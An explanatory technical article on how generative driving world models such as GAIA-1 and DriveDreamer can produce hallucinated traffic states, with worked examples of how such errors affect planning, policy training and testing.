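# Hallucinated states in generative driving world models used for prediction and planning

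## Driving world models and what counts as a hallucinated state

A driving world model is a learned model that predicts how a traffic scene will evolve, usually given an action the vehicle might take. It takes recent camera footage and a proposed action, such as holding speed in the current lane, and generates a video of the next few seconds as the cameras might record them. The ego vehicle is the one that carries the cameras and whose actions need planning. Developers use these models to compare manoeuvres before the vehicle carries one out, to train driving software without sending a car onto the road, and to test that software.

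A driving world model can generate convincing video that gets the traffic wrong, for example by adding a car that does not exist or leaving out one that does. A hallucinated state is a predicted scene state that looks plausible but conflicts with the observations, or with what the real scene could produce under the given action. Hansen and Wang (2026) note in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that researchers borrowed the word from work on language models. They apply it to any output that is "fluent and visually plausible, yet decoupled from reality", though they study simulated control tasks rather than driving.

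### From footage to a predicted future

Driving world models differ in their inputs and outputs. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) lists inputs including camera images, laser range scans, radar and detailed maps. It also lists types of conditioning, the information that steers the generation, including text, object boxes and planned paths. Some models output top-down maps or grids of occupied space instead of images.

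A driving world model learns a probability distribution. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) defines its model as a function that takes past images, past vehicle positions and the next position, and returns a distribution over the next image. Much of the confusion about hallucination comes from forgetting that a generated video is a single draw from that distribution.

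Most designs have three parts. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a short numerical description of the scene. In the model by Goff and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, the encoder turns a frame of 128 by 256 pixels, which has about 98,000 colour values, into a grid of 16 by 32 cells with four numbers in each, or 2,048 numbers in total. A dynamics model then predicts the next latent state from the earlier ones and the action. A decoder turns the prediction back into an image.

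Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes the chain with a running memory $h_t$, which the model updates from the previous memory, latent state and action:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

When a real image is available, the encoder computes the latent state $z_t$ from it. When the model predicts beyond the present, there is no image to encode, so it uses the predicted $\hat z_t$ as input to the next step. A rollout is a future predicted this way, with each step building on earlier predictions. (Oh reserves "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment; in driving, the word more often means a vehicle's path.) An error at any stage becomes input to later stages. If the encoder misses a partly visible car, the dynamics model then predicts the future of a street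 without that car, even if it makes no error of its own.

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element at a time, each conditioned on those before it. Language models generate text this way, and GAIA-1 applies the method to driving by predicting image codes in sequence. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next element and draws one. The draw is then fixed, and later elements have to fit it. If an early draw turns a shadow beside a parked van into open road, later frames will tend to show open road there too, which makes the video more coherent.

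A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over several steps until an image or video remains. Developers add varying amounts of noise to real footage and train the network to recover the clean version. During generation, the past frames and the proposed action guide each step of noise removal. Some diffusion models produce a whole clip at once. Goff and colleagues' model instead generates one frame at a time, making each in 15 denoising steps and adding it to the context before starting the next. To limit the build-up of errors from frame to frame, they corrupted the past frames in 30% of the training samples while labelling them as clean. This step, which they describe as essential, taught the model to continue from imperfect context.

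### Three uses, and how an error reaches the road

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a side street at 50 km/h. A car is stopped at the entrance to the side street, half hidden by a parked van, with one headlight and part of the bonnet showing. Given the action "hold speed", the world model generates three seconds of video in which the side street is empty. The effects this error can have depend on how the video is used. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes between planning with the model, learning from imagined experience, and using the model to evaluate a policy, which is the part of a driving system that turns observations into actions.

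Planning uses predictions online, to choose the vehicle's actions as it drives. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a typical procedure. The system generates one future for each of several candidate paths, computes each path's reward by multiplying a safety term by a weighted average of time margin, progress and comfort, and selects the path with the highest reward. In the side-street case, the model falsely predicts an empty street, so the safety term is not reduced. Holding speed scores better on progress than braking, so the vehicle holds speed. Only the vehicle's independent checks, if it has any, can prevent the false prediction from leading to that manoeuvre.

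Developers can use a world model offline to train a driving policy. The policy drives inside generated video, and developers adjust it according to the results. It may never use the world model again after training, but it keeps the habits it learned there. For example, a policy that has passed thousands of half-hidden cars, all of which vanished before they affected it, has had no reason to learn to slow down for one. Goff and colleagues trained a policy inside a world model and released it in openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. In a separate simulator, it passed 24 of 24 lane-centring tests and 19 of 20 lane-change tests, and 500 users then drove with it over about two months. The researchers also found that when they commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the world model's images showed a somewhat smaller shift. The road results provide little evidence about the effects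 of invented or missing traffic, because the learned policy only steered, and a conventional controller with radar handled the distance to other vehicles. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) goes a step further and describes improving a driving model that already works through reinforcement learning (training by reward) inside a world-model simulator.

Testing is also offline. The world model simulates the road, and developers watch how a finished policy behaves on it. If the half-hidden car disappears, a policy that would have hit it passes the test, and the error then affects real driving through a person's decision to release the software. An invented car can make a sound policy fail, which wastes time and may push developers towards needless caution. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such tests depends on whether the simulated conditions cover the real ones and on how independent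 the evaluating model is of the system under test. Independence is easy to lose, since a company that trains both on the same recordings may give both the same blind spots.

### Contradictions, impossibilities and over-read samples

The empty side street contradicts what the cameras recorded. A headlight and a bonnet were in view, and a car still exists when a van covers it. *World Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early driving example from DriveDreamer, a diffusion model, in which a red and a silver vehicle stand in a car park in one frame and are gone in the next. Hidden objects are a recurring weak point. Outside driving, *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) tests video models on three balls that roll behind a screen and should come out in the same order, colours and number. It reports a failure in which the balls' exit did not fit their earlier paths.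 Planners that generate no video can also lose track of hidden objects. In *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026), the planner SparseDrive drops a road user once another vehicle fully covers it, and the planned path then crosses the path the road user took.

Other predictions show the scene changing in a way that cannot happen. The half-hidden car might glide through the parked van, or appear in the far lane a tenth of a second later. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) defines this formally and tests the definition in simulated navigation, not driving. Let $R(z_t)$ be the set of states reachable from the present state under any action, and $R(z_t, a_t)$ the smaller set reachable under the action actually taken. A prediction is hallucinated if it falls outside the smaller set, meaning that it has negligible probability under the real dynamics. A car passing through a van lies outside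 both sets. If the proposed action was to hold speed but the video shows the ego vehicle stopping short of the side street, the predicted state is still hallucinated, because the vehicle could reach it only by taking a different action, braking.

The wrong-action case may be the worse of the two for a planner, because the model predicts the outcome of a safe manoeuvre for a dangerous one while every frame obeys physics. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* found this in practice when it gave two driving world models, Vista and GEM, a frame from half a second before real collisions and the path that the ego vehicle drove. When the generated video avoided the crash, the most common reason was that the generated ego vehicle left its given path, for example by slowing or stopping.

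Now suppose the video shows the car waiting at the side street until the ego vehicle has passed. The video shows a possible future, since it contradicts no observation and breaks no physical rule. But a planner that treats it as the forecast assumes that the car will wait, which the observations do not support. Strictly speaking, the hallucination is in the planner's interpretation and not in the frames, but the vehicle still holds its speed, as it did for the empty street.

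### When a wrong prediction is not an error

A sampled future can therefore fail to come true even when the model has made no mistake. Suppose that in situations like this one the waiting car pulls out one time in five. A perfect world model would show it pulling out in a fifth of its samples. A randomly chosen sample would then match what really happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and differ from it about a third of the time. This makes the distance between a prediction and what was later recorded a poor measure of hallucination in traffic. Alrasheed and colleagues allow for several valid successors to a state, although their own test environments are deterministic and have exactly one.

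A set of samples can have the wrong frequencies even when every sample is possible, and no inspection of single videos would reveal the error. Suppose a second model shows the car pulling out one time in fifty. A planner that draws ten samples will miss the danger entirely about 11% of the time with the perfect model and about 82% of the time with the second.

There is evidence that driving models favor safe outcomes. The recordings that developers train on almost always end safely, and the Wisconsin group tested whether generated futures do too. They generated a future for each of 100 accident scenes, all of which ended in a collision involving the ego vehicle. Starting half a second before impact, Vista produced the collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. The group's own model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, produced it in 86%. In the collision-free futures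 where the ego vehicle kept to its path, other road users changed course, matched its speed so that the gap never closed, or vanished.

The group chose the scenes because they ended in crashes, so even a well-calibrated model would show some escapes, especially from two seconds out, when there was still time to brake. This is a weak explanation for escapes from half a second out. The new model had also trained on other videos from the same accident collection, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. On uneventful clips from that collection, it showed a false collision in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, so it was not simply generating crashes everywhere.

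The skew also affected which action the system chose. In six trials with a research van, a pedestrian dummy on a cart crossed the road, in some of them from behind a parked car. At each decision point the system compared the futures generated for driving on and for braking. Choices based on Vista's futures were all correct before the dummy moved, but once it had started to cross, 30% were correct and the rest favoured driving on towards it. The new model's futures led to braking every time after the crossing began, but also to three early brakings before it. Six staged trials at low speed are not enough to estimate a rate for real traffic, but they show that a skewed set of futures can change the chosen action.

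### Two kinds of uncertainty

Whether the half-hidden car pulls out depends on a driver the cameras cannot see, so the footage does not determine what will happen. Training the model on ten times as many recordings would not change that. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues insist that it is not in itself a failure. The model fails when it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right.

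Epistemic uncertainty arises when a model has learned too little about a situation. For example, the training recordings may include few cars edging out from behind vans at night, or they may include many such scenes but hardly any in which the ego vehicle held its speed instead of slowing. This uncertainty depends on data coverage, which is how well the training data represents a given combination of scene and action. More recordings of that combination would reduce it.

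If another driver has not decided what to do, the ego vehicle should leave room for both outcomes, and a spread of sampled futures is useful to the planner. If the model has learned too little, the planner should give the samples less weight. These cases are hard to tell apart from the samples. Ten videos may disagree for either reason, and even if they agree, they may all reproduce the same pattern from the training data.

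### Hallucinated futures and false detections

Engineers also use "hallucination" for errors in perception, the part of a driving system that identifies what is around the vehicle now. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) uses the word for perceiving an obstacle that does not exist or missing a real one. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) links such errors to reported road incidents, including phantom braking in Tesla's camera-based driver assistance and collisions between Cruise vehicles and stationary or partly hidden pedestrians.

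If the detector overlooks the headlight behind the van, the error is a missed detection. A hallucinated future occurs when the detector reports the car correctly but the generated video then loses it. One error can lead to the other, and Wang and colleagues propose assigning a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. A detection can be checked sooner than a predicted future because it describes the present, so a second sensor or the next camera frame can reveal a mistake almost at once.

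No sensor can check a prediction about the next three seconds when the planner has to decide. As Alrasheed and colleagues point out, the planner may already have acted by the time the true future arrives. At 50 km/h the ego vehicle covers about 42 metres in those three seconds. Even afterwards, only the prediction for the action the vehicle took can be compared with what happened, because the other actions were never carried out. A check made before the planner acts therefore has to rely on other evidence. Comparison with earlier frames can reveal that a car has wrongly vanished, and physical rules can rule out a car driving through a van. But if a car pulls out in one sample out of fifty when it should do so in one out of five, no single video shows the error, and only a record of many similar encounters could reveal it.

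## GAIA-1: futures built from sampled image tokens

GAIA-1 is a driving world model that the British self-driving company Wayve built in 2023. It generates video from recent footage, a planned speed and steering curvature, a text description, or a mix of these. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) describes three networks: an image tokenizer with 0.3 billion parameters, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 6.5 billion that predicts the future, and a video decoder with 2.6 billion that renders it. The half-hidden car at the side street can be lost in any of these networks. Wayve trained them on 4,700 hours of its own driving in London, about 420 million images.

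### Turning a frame into 576 tokens

In GAIA-1, a token is a whole number that stands for a patch of the image. The tokenizer takes frames of 288 by 512 pixels and shrinks them by a factor of 16 in both directions, which leaves a grid of 18 by 32, or 576, positions. At each position, it computes a list of numbers describing the patch, finds the closest match in a learned table of 8,192 entries (the model's vocabulary), and keeps only that entry's index as the token.

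A raw frame takes up about 3.5 million bits. The coded frame has 576 tokens, each using 13 bits to pick one of 8,192 table entries, for a total of 7,488 bits, or about 470 times fewer. Compression on this scale has to discard detail. If the visible headlight is ten pixels wide, it falls within one or two patches that also contain the edge of the van, and the closest table entry may be one usually used for the edge of a van. The transformer never receives the original pixels, so it cannot recover the car.

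Hu and colleagues wanted the tokens to carry meaning rather than fine texture, so they trained the tokenizer to match the features of DINO, an existing image network. Patches of the same class, such as vehicle or road, ended up with similar codes. This should help a clearly visible car stay a car, but it can lose detail. When Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues added DINO matching to their own token-based driving model in *Orbis* (2025), the error score for reconstructed images rose from 9.33 to 12.17, while the error score for generated video fell from 1,331 to 1,214. Splitting each code into one part for meaning and one for detail lowered the image score to 9.10 and the video score to 533. Neither group reports how many small or partly covered road users are preserved in the tokens, which matters more to a planner than average image quality.

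### Predicting the next token

The transformer receives one long sequence. Each time step contributes 32 text tokens, 576 image tokens and 2 action tokens, for speed and curvature. Wayve trained it on clips of 26 time steps at 6.25 frames a second, which is about 4 seconds of driving and 15,860 tokens. The training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\left(z_{t,i}\mid \mathbf{z}_{<t},\, z_{t,j<i},\, \mathbf{c}_{\le t},\, \mathbf{a}_{<t}\right)$$

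Here $z_{t,i}$ is image token $i$ of frame $t$, with $T = 26$ and $n = 576$. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, based on the image tokens of earlier frames ($\mathbf{z}_{<t}$), the tokens already placed in the current frame ($z_{t,j<i}$), the text so far ($\mathbf{c}_{\le t}$) and the earlier actions ($\mathbf{a}_{<t}$). The loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the recorded tokens. A recorded token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

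Every image token counts equally in this sum. If the half-hidden car takes up 4 of the 576 tokens, it accounts for less than 1% of the terms, while the sky accounts for far more. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* describes the same weakness in a diffusion model trained with equal weights, where background and overall appearance dominate the training and the model learns the behaviour of nearby road users poorly. The Wisconsin group therefore gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain road users.

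During training, the earlier tokens always come from real footage, a method called teacher forcing. During generation, the model has to continue from its own tokens, including the bad ones. *Unified Driving Tokens* (2026) describes a newer one-billion-parameter driving model that still uses teacher forcing. Mousakhan and colleagues prepared their token model for faulty context by masking 10% of the frames and 10% of all tokens in training.

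### Three ways to draw a token

GAIA-1 generates one frame by running its transformer 576 times and drawing one token each time. Hu and colleagues compared three rules for drawing tokens by measuring the perplexity of the tokens each rule produced. A single token's perplexity is one divided by the probability the model assigned to it, so a token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20.

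In the GAIA-1 paper, the perplexity of a real frame's tokens fluctuated between low and high values. Always choosing the most likely token kept perplexity extremely low, and the generated future got stuck in a loop. Sampling from the full distribution produced some tokens with extremely high perplexity. These came from what the paper calls the "unreliable tail", the thousands of tokens with very small probabilities, and one such token can put the model in a situation unlike anything in its training data. Sampling from only the 50 most likely tokens produced a perplexity pattern similar to that of the real frame.

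The tail matters because each frame requires many draws. Suppose that at each position the tokens below the top 50 together hold 1% of the probability. A frame sampled from the full distribution would then contain about six of these low-probability tokens.

Cutting off the tail removes rare events along with impossible ones. If a car pulling out of the side street would begin with a token that ranks sixtieth at its position, no sample can begin that way. Other choices also change how often things happen in GAIA-1's videos. Wayve resampled its footage so that rarer places, weather and manoeuvres came up more often than they do on the road. When a text prompt steers the video, GAIA-1 also uses a technique that improves the match with the text by reducing the variety of samples. So if a car pulls out in one of ten GAIA-1 samples, that share is not a measured probability of a car pulling out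 on a real street.

The paper shows that the samples vary. From one clip in which the ego vehicle meets a white vehicle, the model generated one future where the white vehicle reverses to give way and another where the ego vehicle slows down for it. The paper does not compare how often the model generates each outcome with how often each happens in real driving. Mousakhan and colleagues report that rollouts from their own best model are diverse but do not seem to follow the true probabilities.

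Repetition can also persist in a milder form. Mousakhan and colleagues' token model repeated the previous frame's token at about 45% of image positions, compared with 29% in real coded frames. It also missed small movements of objects. At GAIA-1's frame rate, a car creeping out of the side street at one metre per second moves 16 centimetres between frames. A model that copies too much could leave the car standing at the entrance, which would make holding speed look safe. Their model fills in a whole frame over several passes rather than token by token, so these numbers may not apply to GAIA-1.

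In the same study, a model with continuous latent states did better than the one with tokens. *Orbis 2* (2026) lists GAIA-1 among the driving models that use tokens and Vista among the continuous ones. But continuous models can also hallucinate. In one of the Freiburg group's turning tests, Vista's images blurred and the generated ego vehicle stopped within ten seconds. Vista was also one of the two models that missed most of the Wisconsin group's crashes.

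### Why normal perplexity does not certify a true scene

Perplexity measures how unlikely a token is under the model, given the tokens before it, and doesn't compare the token with the actual street. If the tokenizer has already lost the half-hidden car, the model will predict empty tarmac, and the tokens for it will have normal perplexity. A recording from another London street would also have normal perplexity but would be useless as a forecast for this one.

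The similarity that Hu and colleagues found is also in the overall pattern. A frame can have the right mix of expected and unexpected tokens and still have an object in the wrong place. A nonexistent car that takes up four of a frame's 576 tokens hardly changes the pattern. Because later tokens fit earlier ones, most of an invented car's tokens can have low perplexity once the first token of its bonnet is in place.

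Improvements from scale have the same problem. Hu and colleagues predicted GAIA-1's final loss quite accurately from much smaller models, and they concluded that more data and computing power would improve the model further. They measured the loss on roads that were absent from the training set, so the model was not just recalling streets. A lower loss means that the model assigned the recorded tokens a higher probability on average. That may well go along with fewer invented cars, but the paper includes no measurement of them.

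### A context of four seconds

GAIA-1 can take in 26 frames at once. For longer videos it uses a sliding window, dropping the oldest frames as it generates new ones. Hu and colleagues generated stable videos lasting minutes, some without any real footage to start from, but a stable video is not necessarily accurate. After about 4 seconds of generation, the last real frame has left the window and the model predicts from its own output alone. In a five-second rollout, this applies to roughly the last second.

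The window also limits how much of the real past the model can use. Suppose the cameras record a cyclist, and then a bus hides the cyclist for six seconds while the ego vehicle waits at a crossing. No frame in the window now shows the cyclist, so the model can generate an empty road behind the bus without contradicting its input. The prediction is still a hallucinated state, because it conflicts with what the cameras recorded earlier.

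When the ego vehicle turns, GAIA-1 also has to fill in a street that the camera has not yet shown. According to The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles*, Wayve acknowledged that the model mainly predicts a single camera's view, whereas driving requires a view in all directions. The generated street may be plausible, but the planner should not treat a gap in its traffic as one the camera observed.

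### Detail added by the decoder

GAIA-1 turns the tokens into video with a diffusion decoder, which renders 7 frames at a time in 50 denoising steps. Consecutive batches overlap by two frames to connect them. The tokens guide the denoising but don't fully determine many of the pixels. For example, 13 bits per patch may not be enough to show whether a dark shape at the kerb is a bollard or a pedestrian, in which case the decoder draws one or the other.

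Wayve also trained the decoder to depend less closely on the tokens by masking each one with a probability of 15%, which made the video more consistent from frame to frame. Hu and colleagues observed that as the video became more consistent over time, it reflected the content of the tokens less closely. As a compromise, in a random quarter of the denoising steps they blended in a version that treats each frame as a separate image.

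Finally, the decoder raises the frame rate from 6.25 to 25 frames a second, so about three out of four frames in the video have no tokens of their own. It also renders the clip backwards from its last frames, because this gave more stable objects and less flicker on the horizon. If the transformer invents a car near the end of a clip, the decoder has already rendered the car when it gets to the earlier frames, and may smooth over the sudden appearance that would have hinted the car was invented. Hu and colleagues do not test for this. A planner could avoid the problem by scoring the tokens directly, but engineers who watched the video would then be checking something different from what the planner used.

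### How small error rates add up: an illustrative calculation

A five-second future takes 5 × 6.25 × 576 = 18,000 image tokens. Assume that each draw has an independent chance of 1 in 100,000 of producing a derailing token, meaning one that sends the rest of the rollout into a scene that the real street could not produce. This rate is made up for the example. The chance of at least one derailing token per rollout is then

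$$1-(1-0.00001)^{18000}\approx 0.16$$

or about 16%. A planner that generates one rollout for each of five candidate manoeuvres would have a 59% chance of getting at least one derailed rollout among them. To bring the risk for a single rollout below 1%, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1.8 million tokens.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because errors probably cluster in difficult scenes, such as dark streets with many parked cars. In that case, some rollouts would contain several errors and most would contain none. Later tokens can also correct an odd one, and a wrong patch of sky does no harm. But the calculation leaves out everything the tokenizer loses before sampling begins. It shows only that an error rate that sounds negligible per token can be far too high for a plan that depends on thousands of tokens in a row, and it does not estimate GAIA-1's actual error rate.

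### The oncoming car that swerves

Hu and colleagues wanted to show that GAIA-1 can predict the results of actions missing from its training data. Starting from one clip, they made the ego vehicle steer left, hard left, right and hard right at constant speed, and they describe the geometry of the resulting views as accurate. In another example, they forced the vehicle to steer right, which in Britain means towards oncoming traffic, and an oncoming car moved out of the way. They describe this reaction as realistic. According to The Decoder, Wayve took this as a demonstration that the model can anticipate and react to road hazards.

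The figure cannot show that a real driver would have done the same, because it contains one generated future and no recording to compare it with. Hu and colleagues point out that such steering would never have appeared in GAIA-1's training data, because Wayve's drivers drove properly. The model therefore had no examples of how oncoming drivers respond when a Wayve car veers into their lane without reason. It must have assembled the swerve from other situations, and at least two kinds of pattern in the recordings could produce it even if the model had not learned how people react in an emergency.

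In one pattern, an oncoming driver on a narrow street pulls over and the ego vehicle then moves right into the free space. The oncoming driver makes the ego vehicle's move possible, but a model trained to predict what comes next can learn that the two movements go together and show the oncoming car moving aside when someone forces the ego vehicle to steer right. Oh distinguishes observed from forced actions using two expressions from the theory of causation. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an outcome when one observes an action, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ is its probability when someone carries out the action regardless of the circumstances. Footage of careful driving contains a lot of evidence about the first but little about the second.

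The other pattern is that recorded drives rarely end in a crash. The Wisconsin group notes that the drivers and safety operators who collect such footage resolve most conflicts before they escalate. The swerve GAIA-1 generated may be the same kind of escape that Vista and GEM generated in the group's crash scenes. Mousakhan and colleagues describe GAIA-1 as proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to repeat the group's crash test on it.

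Real drivers also react differently. Two cars approaching each other, each at 50 km/h, from 40 metres apart will meet in 1.4 seconds. One driver might swerve, another might brake, and someone looking at the dashboard might do neither. Showing that the videos reflect real reactions would require generating many futures for near misses with a known outcome, then comparing how often the other car swerved in the videos with how often it did on the road. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that the work on Vista and Drive-WM also presents videos of unusual manoeuvres as evidence of what-if reasoning.

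A model's prediction that an oncoming car will cooperate is most dangerous when a planner searches for the future with the highest reward. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied models that treat the vehicle's actions and the world's responses as a single sequence. Hu and colleagues place GAIA-1 in this family. In the paper's toy example, one action brings a reward of 10 or −10 with equal chances, and another brings 6 or 4, so the second is better on average, at 5 against 0. But a search for the sequence with the highest reward selects the first action, because 10 is the highest possible reward. Pulling out to overtake when there is oncoming traffic resembles the first action, since it scores well in any future where the other car makes room.

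Villaflor and colleagues modelled the vehicle's behaviour and the world's responses separately, and had the planner choose the behaviour whose worst predicted future was best. This performed better than the earlier methods in simulated driving, but their experiments did not involve generated video. A planner using GAIA-1 could guard against a bad future only if the model generated it, so if the oncoming car swerved in every sample, even the worst predicted future would look safe.

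### Planning with GAIA-1 remained a prospect

Hu and colleagues mention that control over the ego vehicle makes planning inside the world model possible, but they state that the generation process "does not yet run at real-time". Each second of video requires 3,600 image tokens, sampled one after another, before the decoder can finish its work. To run in real time, the transformer would need to produce a token every 0.28 milliseconds. A planner would need it to be faster still, because a five-second prediction must be ready long before the five seconds are over. The paper adds that many samples can run in parallel, which would help a planner that needs twenty futures instead of one but would not shorten the time needed to generate each future.

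The paper reports no test in which GAIA-1's predictions were used to choose a vehicle's actions. In its press release, Wayve (2023) called the model a tool for training and validating autonomous systems, which is offline use. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) also presents the multi-camera successor as a simulation tool.

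## DriveDreamer: video drawn from predicted boxes and maps

DriveDreamer, a diffusion model from the Chinese company GigaAI and Tsinghua University, first predicts where the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians will be, then generates video to match that layout. GAIA-1 instead represents both what happens in a scene and how it looks in a single stream of image tokens. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue in *DriveDreamer* that the range of possible driving videos is too large to learn well from pixels alone. They trained the model on nuScenes, a public collection whose 700 training clips of about 20 seconds each total less than four hours of driving, compared with 4,700 hours for GAIA-1.

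### Drawing a street from its layout

The drawing network, Auto-DM, adds new layers to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights the team left unchanged. It receives a road map with lane boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, which the system projects into the camera's view to line up with the image. It also receives a 3D box and a category, such as car or pedestrian, for each road user. The system projects the box's eight corners into the image, which gives 16 coordinates. A text prompt sets the weather and time of day.

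The boxes influence the image through this update:

$$v \leftarrow v + \tanh(\eta)\cdot TS\big(\mathcal{F}_s([v, H^p])\big)$$

Here $v$ denotes the image features and $H^p$ the box features. The attention layer $\mathcal{F}_s$ adds information from the boxes to each part of the image, $TS$ keeps only the results that belong to the image, and the learned number $\eta$ scales them. The network receives no measure of how certain each box is, so a box detected with very low confidence has the same format as one confirmed by every sensor.

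In the first training stage, Auto-DM learned to generate single images from recorded layouts, then 32-frame clips with a recorded layout for every frame. In the second stage, it received one real image, the layout at that moment, and the ego vehicle's speed and heading over time, and had to predict the next 16 frames, which is 1.3 seconds of driving at 12 frames a second.

### What ActionFormer predicts

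Future frames have no recorded layout, so the second stage adds a module called ActionFormer. According to the survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025), ActionFormer predicts future states and interactions between the ego vehicle and its environment. But *Ctrl-V* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes DriveDreamer as generating actions along with the video and not conditioning on sequences of boxes.

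According to the original DriveDreamer paper, Auto-DM conditions on sequences of recorded boxes in the first stage. In the second, ActionFormer takes the ego vehicle's actions as given and predicts features of the future road map and boxes, which Auto-DM uses as conditioning instead. A separate part of the network predicts the ego vehicle's later actions from Auto-DM's internal features and the past actions.

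ActionFormer compresses the first layout into a hidden state $h_0$ and updates it at each step:

$$s_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(\mathcal{F}_{ca}(h_t, A_t)),\ \sigma_\theta(\mathcal{F}_{ca}(h_t, A_t))\,I\big), \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathcal{F}_{GRU}(h_t, s_t)$$

The layer $\mathcal{F}_{ca}$ combines the hidden state with the action $A_t$. The module draws a random vector $s_t$ from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on that combination. A small recurrent network, $\mathcal{F}_{GRU}$, computes the next hidden state. The module produces the layout features for one frame from each hidden state.

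The starting layout covers a single moment, and the 16 numbers that describe a box don't include speed. The half-hidden car at the side street would therefore have the same box whether it was standing still or already rolling out. ActionFormer can only infer the car's motion from its position and angle and from how the ego vehicle is driving.

The training objective in the paper has one term for the video and one for the ego vehicle's actions. Neither term compares the predicted layout directly with the recorded one, so a misplaced car influences the module's training only by changing the predicted frames and actions.

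### Recorded boxes and predicted boxes

With recorded layouts, nearly every car in the generated video corresponds to a labelled car. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used this to train detectors, adding new images generated from 4,000 layouts in the nuScenes training set to the real ones. The average precision of the detector BEVFusion rose from 32.8 to 35.8, and that of FCOS3D from 30.2 to 30.9.

In a moving vehicle, a detector supplies the present boxes and ActionFormer predicts the future ones, since no recording of the next second exists. Either can introduce an error before Auto-DM generates any video. If the detector misses a half-hidden car, the layout has no box for it, even though the first image still shows a headlight. The paper doesn't test whether Auto-DM then follows the layout or the image.

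The DriveDreamer paper gives little evidence of how good the predicted layouts are. FVD, a video realism score where lower is better, was 340.8 with ActionFormer and 349.6 for a version that received the actions but no predicted layout. FVD compares generated clips as a group with real ones, and the paper doesn't report how far the predicted boxes were from the true ones.

The planning test was open-loop, meaning the researchers compared the predicted path with the path a human had driven, and no vehicle followed the predicted path. DriveDreamer's path differed from the human's by an average of 0.29 metres over three seconds. AD-MLP, a planner that uses no camera images, also scored 0.29 metres, though its collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19% against DriveDreamer's 0.15%. DriveDreamer never chose between manoeuvres by generating a future for each.

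### One box in the wrong lane

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 50 km/h in the right-hand of two lanes. A car 30 metres ahead is doing 20 km/h and stays in the same lane. Its box in the first frame is correct, but the car sits slightly left of the lane's centre, as cars often do before changing lanes. ActionFormer predicts that the box will move 3.5 metres to the left within half a second. That would require a sideways speed of at least 7 metres per second, which is impossible for a car travelling at 5.6 metres per second, so the predicted box is a hallucinated state rather than a possible future.

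In an image 448 pixels wide from a camera with a 70-degree view, the error amounts to about 37 pixels. Auto-DM draws a car at the new position, with shadow and tail lights, and fills the ego vehicle's lane with tarmac. The first training stage did little to teach it otherwise, because the boxes came from the recordings and marked real cars. The layers that keep successive frames consistent may even make the jump look like a smooth, quick lane change.

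A planner now compares "hold speed" with "brake". If the box were correct, the video for holding speed would end with the car 19 metres ahead and contact 2.3 seconds away, a poor safety margin. Because the box is wrong, the video shows an empty lane and the planner chooses to hold speed, as it did at the side street.

The consequences depend on why the box moved. If the random draw $s_t$ was unlucky, the prediction made from the next camera frame will probably be right, and the vehicle loses a fraction of a second. If ActionFormer makes the same mistake whenever a car sits left of centre, the error persists while the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres every second. To match the other car's speed in time, the ego vehicle must brake at 2.6 m/s² if it starts after two seconds, and at 6.9 m/s², which is emergency braking, if it starts after three. The reverse error, a box moved from the left lane into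 the ego vehicle's lane, makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily and puts the traffic behind it at risk.

A simple rule about sideways speed would catch this box before Auto-DM draws it. Once the video exists, a checker first has to find the car in the pixels. Separating layout from drawing is therefore an advantage over a model that predicts only images, but DriveDreamer doesn't fully use it. It keeps the predicted layout as internal features, which the team found more robust than pixels, so a developer would have to add a decoder to read the boxes.

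Ctrl-V draws its predicted boxes as a video, with colours and markings for each object's identity, type and direction, and a second network turns this into realistic footage. Luo and colleagues evaluate separately whether the boxes match the true paths and whether the drawn objects match the boxes. In one example, they generate three different sets of box paths from the same inputs and render each as its own clip. Rendering objects that match the boxes does not make a clip more likely to match what happens. Ctrl-V also receives the boxes of the clip's final frame, which a vehicle on the road would not have.

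### DriveDreamer-2: scenes made to order

DriveDreamer's successor, *DriveDreamer-2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), no longer needs a recorded layout. A user types a request, such as a car cutting in on a rainy day. A version of the language model GPT-3.5, fine-tuned for this task, turns the request into a short program built from a library of 18 functions, and the program computes paths for the ego vehicle and the other road users. A diffusion model then draws a road map to fit the paths, and a video generator renders the scene for six cameras.

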